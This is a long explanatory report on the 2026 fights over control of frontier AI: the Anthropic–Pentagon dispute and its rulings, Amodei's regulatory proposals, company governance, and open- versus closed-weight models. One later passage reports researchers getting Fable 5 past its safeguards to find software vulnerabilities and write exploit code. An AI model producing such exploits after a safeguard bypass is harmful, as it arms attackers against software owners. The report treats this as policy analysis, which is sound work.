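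Barak works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real, but he worries that governments will use them to justify too much control. He thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in the McCarthy era or under the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden exposed, even though the Soviet spies and terrorists were real. He also distrusts any plan to centralise AI now and share it later, since bloody revolutions have often ended in authoritarian rule. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, likewise takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He proposes a well-funded research commons as an alternative to both central control and unconditional openness.

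Barak credits checks and balances with keeping America free. If Ball is right, those checks worked because presidents needed the help of people who could refuse, so keeping the same institutions on paper may not be enough. Davidson and colleagues propose more concrete checks. Independent suppliers, split command and well-equipped auditors would each leave somebody able to stop an unlawful plan.

Neither Ball nor Barak says how many independent holders of frontier AI would be enough, and both work for one of the companies that such a system would have to restrain. Ball also doesn't say who would decide which risks belong in his small category. Whoever decided this would have a good deal of power over how much of the strongest AI everyone else could use.

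## Should a government or a company have the last word?

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) clashed over who decides how the military may use a frontier model. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses that the law might allow, and the government punished the company for refusing to drop those restrictions. Two federal courts have since ruled on the punishment, one in favor of Anthropic and the other in favor of the government.

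### What the Pentagon asked for

The two sides agree on most of the facts, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic supplied them with a special version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence or for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a person making the decision. The Pentagon did not object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

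In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and weapons. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

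On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and the military's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

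Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted Anthropic, and the company estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they remained in force.

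OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Hit With New Blow in Orwellian Court Battle* reports that he also wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not given Trump "dictator-style praise", and that he later apologised for the memo's tone. An angry memo from a rival is poor evidence of what OpenAI accepted. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's court docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, signed another brief supporting Anthropic.

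### Two courts and two laws

Because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, federal district judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond before imposing the measures.

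The government's whole written case was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot see the military's prompts, change a deployed model or switch it off, and the government then backed away from the claim. Michael's own conduct also weakened the government's case. Two days after signing a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

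Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September the court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon supply chains under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the judges distinguished the two laws.

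| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a "supply chain risk" under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The Pentagon's failure to follow required procedure | A harmful error | A harmless error |
| Result | Permanent ban on enforcing the measures | The exclusion stands |

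The difference between the statutes explains much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about what had happened. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. Lin had considered both incidents minor. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. One unnamed executive had raised a question about the operation with a contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

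The appeals judges also worried that nobody can fully predict an AI model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao at the May hearing: "This is a fundamental black box." Every frontier model is unpredictable in this way, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier on this count than its rivals. Anthropic differed from them in the contract term it refused and in what it said about it.

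According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By that reasoning, a supplier can be a risk without being hostile. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

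On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote on 20 November, the request was still pending and the exclusion remained in force.

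### Why elected officials should outrank a supplier

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that voters can remove the officials who direct a war but have no control over a supplier. In its view, a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but may not become part of military systems and then keep what Joel Thayer, a lawyer at AFPI, calls a "private veto over lawful operations". Altman's principles of April 2026 likewise call for democratic processes, not AI laboratories alone, to settle the key decisions.

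Michael's testimony in the court record supports this side. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic probably meant to be flexible, but no commander would want to depend on a company executive to decide by phone, during a military operation, whether the operation could use Claude.

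Anthropic's defenders accept most of this. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the defenders object to the punishment. According to Lawfare, the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to drop a vendor; it "just needs to follow the law." The government can decide how to fight a war without controlling what a company sells. It could have let the contract lapse and bought another model, as Amodei had offered to help it do.

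The argument for giving an elected government the last word is weakest when that government breaks the law. A clause allowing "all lawful uses" forbids unlawful ones, but the government first decides what is lawful, and the supplier cannot see what the model is doing. If a president had the intelligence agencies monitor his opponents, and government lawyers approved it in secret, the clause would not stop him. This is a real possibility, since a federal judge found that the administration acted unlawfully in this dispute.

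But Anthropic's two limits would not have stopped such a president either, because they were only promises in a contract and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. At most, they would have given a whistleblower a clear breach to report and Anthropic a reason to withhold its next model.

A model trained to refuse would be a stronger barrier, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it harder for companies to supply one. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, and that the Pentagon could exclude the company for that reason. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train military AI to refuse to help with a coup, but a company that did so might now face the same exclusion. A court could still distinguish the two cases, because the government would have to explain why it needed a model without that safeguard.

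### Why a supplier may refuse

Amodei gave two reasons for refusing, and they carry different weight. The first, that Claude is too unreliable to control weapons, is a technical claim. Anthropic knows its model's failures better than anyone, but the Pentagon can test the claim, and a better model might make it outdated. The second, his objection to mass surveillance, is mainly political. He thinks the law has not caught up with the technology and that Anthropic should not help the government exploit the gap. A chief executive has no more authority on that question than any other citizen, though a citizen may decline to help with something legal that he thinks is wrong.

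A company that answers to nobody could abuse the same freedom. It could refuse to support a war that most voters want, or supply only agencies whose heads it likes. The harm would depend on whether the government could buy a comparable model elsewhere. Hegseth said it could, and in that case a refusal costs the government money and causes some delay. If one company were far ahead of the rest, its refusal would amount to the veto Hegseth complained of. A supplier's right to refuse is therefore easier to defend while several companies are competing for the lead than after one has won.

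Competition protects the public only if the government cannot punish one company for refusing its demands as a warning to the others. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work in AI told her that the measures would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers. If every supplier concludes that refusing would ruin it, none of them will act as a check on the government, however many there are. This is a good reason to prefer Lin's answer, under which the Pentagon may switch suppliers but may not try to destroy the one it leaves.

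Either way, a contract negotiation is a bad place to decide how far a government may watch its own citizens. Officials and executives negotiate in private, and the next administration or chief executive can reopen the terms. The contract also binds only one supplier, while Congress could pass a law that binds all of them. If Anthropic had won every point, the Pentagon could still have bought the same surveillance from another company.

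### Amodei's limits on the state

In June, three months after the lawsuits began, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed laws that would have much of the same effect as Anthropic's two contract terms. The laws would apply to every agency and supplier.

He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, ideally for the police as well as the army, but not their use against foreign enemies, because he thinks democracies may need them for that, as Ukraine might against Russia. He wants the weapons, and especially any system that directs many of them, to respond to courts, legislation and senior human commanders instead of simply following orders. A judge or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority and obey it.

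An off switch would let a court stop soldiers without their cooperation, which no court has been able to do before, but it would also be the first thing an enemy tried to hack. A judge could use it only if someone told her what the weapons were doing in time for her to act. Training the weapons to recognise legitimate authority avoids that delay, but, as Davidson and colleagues describe, two authorities may each claim to be the legitimate one in a constitutional crisis.

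American agencies can buy data that people have given to private companies, such as their internet provider, and analyse it in bulk. Amodei's third proposal would end purchases for this purpose. Suppose one company sells records of where phones have been, another sells shopping histories and a third sells lists of websites visited. An analyst could once have combined these for a few suspects, but AI could do it for everyone and infer who is ill, who is having an affair and who attended a protest. Of his four proposals, this one seems the easiest to put into law, because it forbids something agencies do now, and the purchases leave records, such as invoices, that an auditor can check.

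The fourth would give people facing a regulator, a prosecution or other hostile government action a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in the same case. Amodei suggests basing it on existing guarantees, such as the constitutional right to a lawyer. The idea is attractive, but the rule would need to cover computing time and specify who pays for it, because a tax office that runs ten thousand copies of a model for a month will find more than a taxpayer who runs one copy for an evening. It would also have to deal with models that the government keeps secret.

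### Testing AI models like aircraft

Amodei's model for regulating AI companies is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Anthropic had previously sought mainly transparency laws, which require AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model.

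Under the proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Companies would also have to protect their model weights, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents promptly.

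The analogy with aviation is only partly convincing. Engineers know from long experience how aircraft fail, and a crash is hard to hide, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control. Amodei concedes that fixed lists of requirements have worked badly even in Anthropic's own voluntary policy. He says that rules that matter little can take up most of the effort, while the real dangers turn out to be missing from the list. Private testers that compete for customers may also compete to be lenient, unless the government inspects them closely.

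The proposal focuses on deployment, so it may miss dangers that start inside a company. An executive who kept the strongest model for himself, or gave it a hidden loyalty, would not need to release it. To catch this, regulators would have to test models before the developer's own staff relied on them, which would slow research and meet far more resistance.

A government that has just tried to punish a developer for its opinions could also abuse the power to block releases. Officials who were angry with Anthropic could hold up its next model for six months by saying that the cyber tests were inconclusive. Amodei recognizes this risk. He would limit the power to the four dangers and add protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", though he does not say what the protection would be. Written reasons, published test results and a quick appeal to a court would help. But the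 D.C. Circuit has just excused the Pentagon for skipping procedures that Congress had made mandatory, in a case where the government invoked national security. A law on AI testing would therefore have to state plainly that skipping a step makes a decision invalid.

Amodei asked for this regime while the same government was trying to shut his company out, which counts in his favour. The regime would also suit Anthropic, which already does much of the required testing and could bear the cost more easily than a small competitor. Neither point settles whether the regime is a good idea, but together they suggest that he does not think the company's own judgment is enough. He writes that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and compares the danger from companies to that posed by the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state.

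### Who controls the companies?

In addition to regulation, Amodei wants AI companies to divide power internally more than private firms usually do. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He discusses it in one sentence and says the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

Such a trust matters most when pursuing the mission costs the company money, as it did in February. It can restrain executives only if it can replace directors against the wishes of founders and shareholders, and if neither group can abolish it or choose its members. Otherwise it can only advise and object, and the people who hold the votes will decide.

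The pressure on Anthropic to give up its two contract terms has probably grown. The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day. Investors who paid those prices expect large profits, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of its exclusion from military contracts. Some investors may decide that the two terms are not worth that loss.

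New shareholders' power over a company depends on how many votes their shares carry. If the founders own 15 percent of the company and every share has one vote, the other owners can easily outvote them. If the founders' shares carry ten votes each, as they do at some technology companies, the founders hold about 64 percent of the votes and the other owners cannot outvote them. This protects the company's principles from market pressure but makes them depend on the character of a few people. Under either arrangement, members of the public can vote only if they buy shares.

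OpenAI took a different approach, announcing in May 2025 that its non-profit would keep control of the business. A non-profit has no shareholders to satisfy, which should make it easier to turn down a profitable contract. But the directors of many non-profits choose their own successors, which leaves only regulators and courts to hold them accountable from outside. Both companies can be judged by Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 test of whether a structure would be safe under a leader with bad intentions. A structure passes if somebody could stop a founder who decided to drop every limit on surveillance, and it is hard to see who could do that at a company where the founders hold most of the votes.

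Internal checks also don't reduce the high cost of building AI, so even a perfectly governed company would be one of very few. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, quotes Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that AI requiring huge capital investment is "anti-democratic" by nature.

### Would Amodei hand over control?

In September 2026, in an exchange reproduced by Obsolete, Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would, to "the right combination of governments". When she pressed him on whether he would hand over the company, he was more hesitant. He was concerned that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. He said a combination of democratically elected governments might exercise "some kind of joint governance", but he was not sure about handing over, and it would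 be "the work of years".

Obsolete concludes that Amodei would never accept a fully subordinate position to any government or group of governments. It compares him to an imagined entrepreneur who was first to build nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. The criticism is fair when applied to the interview, in which he offered to accept oversight but did not commit to obeying. It is less fair to his written proposals, which would let a government block his releases and so give it the last word on the decision that matters most to his business.

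His fear of a single government is also reasonable, since one government had tried to cripple his company. The timing is harder to defend. In June he wrote that another year or two of progress would likely produce AI equal to a country of geniuses. Joint governance that takes years to build could arrive after the systems it was meant to govern, and Anthropic would keep making most of the decisions in the meantime. He has given a similar answer about the constitution, the document that sets out Claude's values. In a February podcast interview, he said representative governments might one day have input into it, but not yet, because legislation is so slow.

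A group of democracies would also need the United States to agree to share its legal authority over Anthropic. In the month of the interview, the White House was opposing a global regulator at the UN.

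## Should the strongest models be open to everyone or restricted?

Most AI models probably do more good than harm when their developers publish the weights. The decision is harder for the few models that could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, because nobody can recall published weights. Restricting a dangerous model to approved users lowers the risk of misuse, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever approves them. In 2026 that was first Anthropic and then, increasingly, the US government.

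### From an account to a download

A developer can offer a model as a closed service, give different users different versions, or publish the weights.

| | Users | Rival developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Use the model on the company's terms, behind its safeguards | Can question the model and distil its answers | The company's home government can order changes or a shutdown |
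| Tiered access | Most get a version with the riskiest abilities blocked; approved users get more | Can distil the restricted version | The home government can also press the company about whom to approve |
| Open weights | Run and modify the model if they have the hardware | Can copy the model and build on it | Any government can run the model, even in secret, and none can recall it |

Rivals can still use a model that is offered only through a closed service. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI compared its new model with the best American ones in July 2026, it ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through several of the tests itself, according to its paper *Kimi K3*. Rivals can also distil a closed model by training their own on its outputs, at least until the company notices and cuts them off.

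A developer can also combine these choices over time. It could give its strongest model to people who defend computer networks, offer everyone else a restricted version, and publish the weights a year later, after the defenders have fixed the flaws they found with it. This works only if no rival publishes an equally capable model first, but open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only months.

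### The case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for openness in July 2024, the same week as Altman's op-ed. Apple had long limited what Meta could offer on iPhones, and he did not want another company to have that power over his AI products. He also expected China to steal American models even if they were closed, so he thought closing them would mainly hurt start-ups and universities. But a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

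Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, made a similar case in his first post on X, on 24 July 2026. Noqta quotes him as writing that open models "enable sovereignty" and that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". By sovereignty he meant roughly that a country can run its own AI without a foreign supplier's permission. He was promoting an open letter to American policymakers, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

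The letter's signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or a small company adapt a model to its own work, keep its data private, and avoid paying frontier prices for simple tasks. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since attackers can breach a closed model, or it can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws. They compare this to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet.

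The comparison with software is the weakest part of the letter. The Chinese technology site Huxiu objects in *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) that nobody can read a model's billions of numbers line by line, as a programmer reads source code. Outsiders can still test an open-weight model thoroughly, which is useful.

Repairs also work differently for open models than for open-source software. Software users install a fix for a security hole because the hole endangers them. But if a model's flaw is that it will help with an attack, the people most likely to exploit the flaw will keep the old copy.

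The argument about defence is stronger because a recent case supports it. The AI company Hugging Face had to contain the July break-in by agents built with OpenAI models. Its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, whose safeguards could not identify Hugging Face as the defender. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to his account in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. The incident shows that a closed model can fail a defender during an attack, but one case cannot show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

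Openness also brings influence abroad. If American companies release no strong open models, governments that want their own AI will build on Chinese ones and inherit their omissions about Chinese politics. But China can also use openness to gain influence. Fortune (2026) notes that Xi Jinping had just adopted the language of openness, and that Huang himself had called Chinese open models "excellent".

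### The case for restriction

A closed model has several layers of protection, and most of them are lost if its weights are released. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the layers for Fable 5, which the company released on 9 June. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block the model if a request or an answer looks harmful. Afterwards, it analyses usage for patterns of misuse. Only the effects of the training are in the weights, and further training can remove them.

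These layers do not make a closed model completely safe. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round safeguards. But a company can repair a model that runs on its own servers. After researchers at Amazon found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic could apply the fix to every user at once, which a developer cannot do after publishing a model's weights.

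The signatories reply that attackers already have advanced AI, so defenders need models that are just as good. This is plausible in computer security, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it the same day, although a hospital that rarely updates its machines may stay exposed for months. It is less plausible in biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop. In a post for Anthropic, Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, and estimates that defending against such a virus would take several years at best.

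The harm from releasing a model depends on what attackers can already get. If a Chinese company has published a model that can write a certain kind of attack code, releasing an American model with the same ability adds little danger. Restriction matters most for the first model to cross a dangerous threshold. Even then, it may delay attackers only for the months it takes another developer to publish an equally capable model. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, but not to stockpile vaccines against an unknown virus.

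Both sides can therefore be right about different models. The general benefits the letter lists mostly come from models well below the frontier, which can do specialised work cheaply, while the case for restriction concerns a few abilities of the strongest models. A rule that treated all open weights alike would either forbid many harmless models or permit the rare dangerous one.

### Kimi K3 and the push against Chinese models

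Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the question urgent in Washington. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model unsettled Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Moonshot first offered it online in July and published its weights on the 27th.

Moonshot's own results put K3 close to the leading models. On FrontierSWE, a coding test, it scored 81.2, between Fable 5's 86.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 71.3. It trailed Fable 5 by more on a broad test of expert knowledge, scoring 43.5 without tools to Fable 5's 53.3. K3 beat Fable 5 on another coding test, SWE-Marathon, but Fable 5 fell back on 35 percent of those tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered its score. K3 was well behind the American models on the cyberattack tests that the British and American institutes ran.

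The Trump administration reacted before anyone could download the model. On 20 July, it was reported to be reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration would investigate whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property, and that it could impose sanctions on them. According to Huxiu, other measures under discussion include adding Chinese developers to a trade blacklist and requiring American firms to disclose their use of Chinese models.

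American companies that depend on cheap models began to object. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that on 22 July a trade group wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups, arguing that they needed access to foreign open-weight models to stay in business. Two days later 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers access to more computing power.

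The letter never mentions China, but its passage on distillation bears on the accusations against Chinese developers. The signatories call distillation a normal way to improve models and say that the law should deal separately with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Huxiu complains that they never say where normal distillation ends and unlawful extraction begins, which matters because distillation can be routine research or an industrial-scale breach of contract.

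### Did OpenAI sign?

OpenAI signed the letter only after it was published. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. News stories from that day, such as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, were therefore correct to call OpenAI absent. By the next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI. Microsoft's later list, which had passed 270 names by 3 August, includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but still not Anthropic.

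OpenAI seemed to change its position quickly. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) still described the two companies as allies wary of open weights. The next day, Greg Brockman told reporters that having more models was a good thing, and on 24 July Altman wrote that he was "glad to see" the letter. Signing required little of OpenAI, because the letter asks the government not to restrict open weights but doesn't ask any company to publish its own.

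Commercial interest also explains many of the other signatures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Hugging Face hosts open-weight models for download. Huxiu notes that two investment firms signed alongside a lobbying group they had founded, so the letter represented at least one interest more than once. As with Altman's op-ed, the signatories' motives do not determine whether the argument is right.

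### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He did not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and that testing should decide the question for each model.

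He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main fears. An authoritarian government might train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army, which a ban on using published models would not prevent. Criminals and terrorists might misuse a powerful model, but the ban would apply to few of them because few run legitimate American businesses. The ban would protect Anthropic from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

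Instead he repeated his calls for chip controls and for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wanted action against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had already warned that closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which big companies use safety rules to keep smaller ones out. AI Central also notes that Amodei's proposals match Anthropic's commercial interests, since chip controls and action against distillation protect its investment in frontier models. Mandatory testing is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because it would bind Anthropic too and exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

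However, the same tests would affect open and closed models differently. A tester can judge a closed model together with its classifiers and monitoring. To judge an open-weight model fairly, the tester would have to remove its safeguards, since an attacker would do the same. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus could therefore pass if it were offered as a closed service but fail if its weights were released. For the most capable models, the test could effectively ban open weights until someone finds a way to remove the dangerous knowledge. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open-weight models safer.

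That difference may be justified, because the risks differ. But if only the United States required the test, it would mostly restrain American developers, and people everywhere could still download a Chinese model that had not undergone it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes China would join, at least to prevent biological attacks.

### Who can run Kimi K3?

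Free weights are useful only to people with the hardware to run them. K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. Suppose each takes up 4 bits of memory. A byte is 8 bits, so

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take at least 18 chips (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). The text the model is working on would need additional memory.

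The actual file is somewhat larger because Moonshot stores some of the weights at higher precision. The chip maker AMD (2026) measured it at about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill 20 of those chips. K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", sections of the network that specialise during training, and uses only 16 of them for each piece of text. This reduces computation but not memory use, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next piece needs different ones.

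Newer chips make K3 easier to run. AMD ran it on a single server with eight of its chips, each with about 309 gigabytes of memory. A text of a million tokens would take up only about 15 more gigabytes on each chip. AMD was testing whether the model worked, not how fast it could serve customers. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a service with many users, according to the cloud company Northflank.

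Hyperstack, which rents out chips, reports running K3 for $64 an hour at its discounted rate for capacity it can take back. At that price, running a copy for a year would cost about $560,000. Few households could afford that, but a company or a well-funded university could, and so could many governments that could never train such a model.

Needing this hardware does little to stop attackers, however. A criminal group would pay about $3,100 to run the model for a weekend. The cost mainly limits how many copies someone can run and for how long, so countries and companies with large data centres gain the most from freely available weights. A small ministry might run one copy to answer its staff's questions, while a large cloud company runs thousands.

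Moonshot also keeps some legal control. Its licence lets most people use, modify and share K3 for free. But a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The licence protects Moonshot from large cloud companies that would otherwise sell its model without paying, but it will not stop someone who means to break the law.

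### Who was allowed to use Claude Mythos?

Anthropic tried tiered access in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Neowin's *Anthropic pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US export control order* says the model went to "a select set of companies around the world". They got access through Project Glasswing, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

In June Anthropic released the next model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of Glasswing partners, who were to use it to defend computer systems. According to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, the customers who could get Mythos 5 were those who already had Mythos Preview. A bank or hospital that Anthropic had not chosen in April therefore still had no access to Mythos 5 in June.

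The classifiers caused a different problem for defenders outside the project. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, because this wide margin makes jailbreaks less useful. A request to find security holes in software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July, when its incident team needed help immediately. Approving such users in advance would have solved the problem only for organisations that knew they would need approval.

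The US government soon gained influence over who got access. In early June, Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their most advanced models before releasing them to trusted partners. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Altman accepted this but complained that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

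The government went further with Anthropic. It barred foreigners from both new models on 12 June, and on 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for the rest of its partners, including the international ones. A foreign company that Anthropic had judged trustworthy in April could lose access because of a US government decision.

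### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government used export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Mondaq, this was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

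The government acted because of the Amazon report on getting past the safeguards. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, adds that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release. In the report, Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. If this is right, the order denied foreign users a capability that a Chinese company's model already had.

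Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check its claim. The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic has since proposed judging jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability, and a low score on that measure seems a good reason not to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people.

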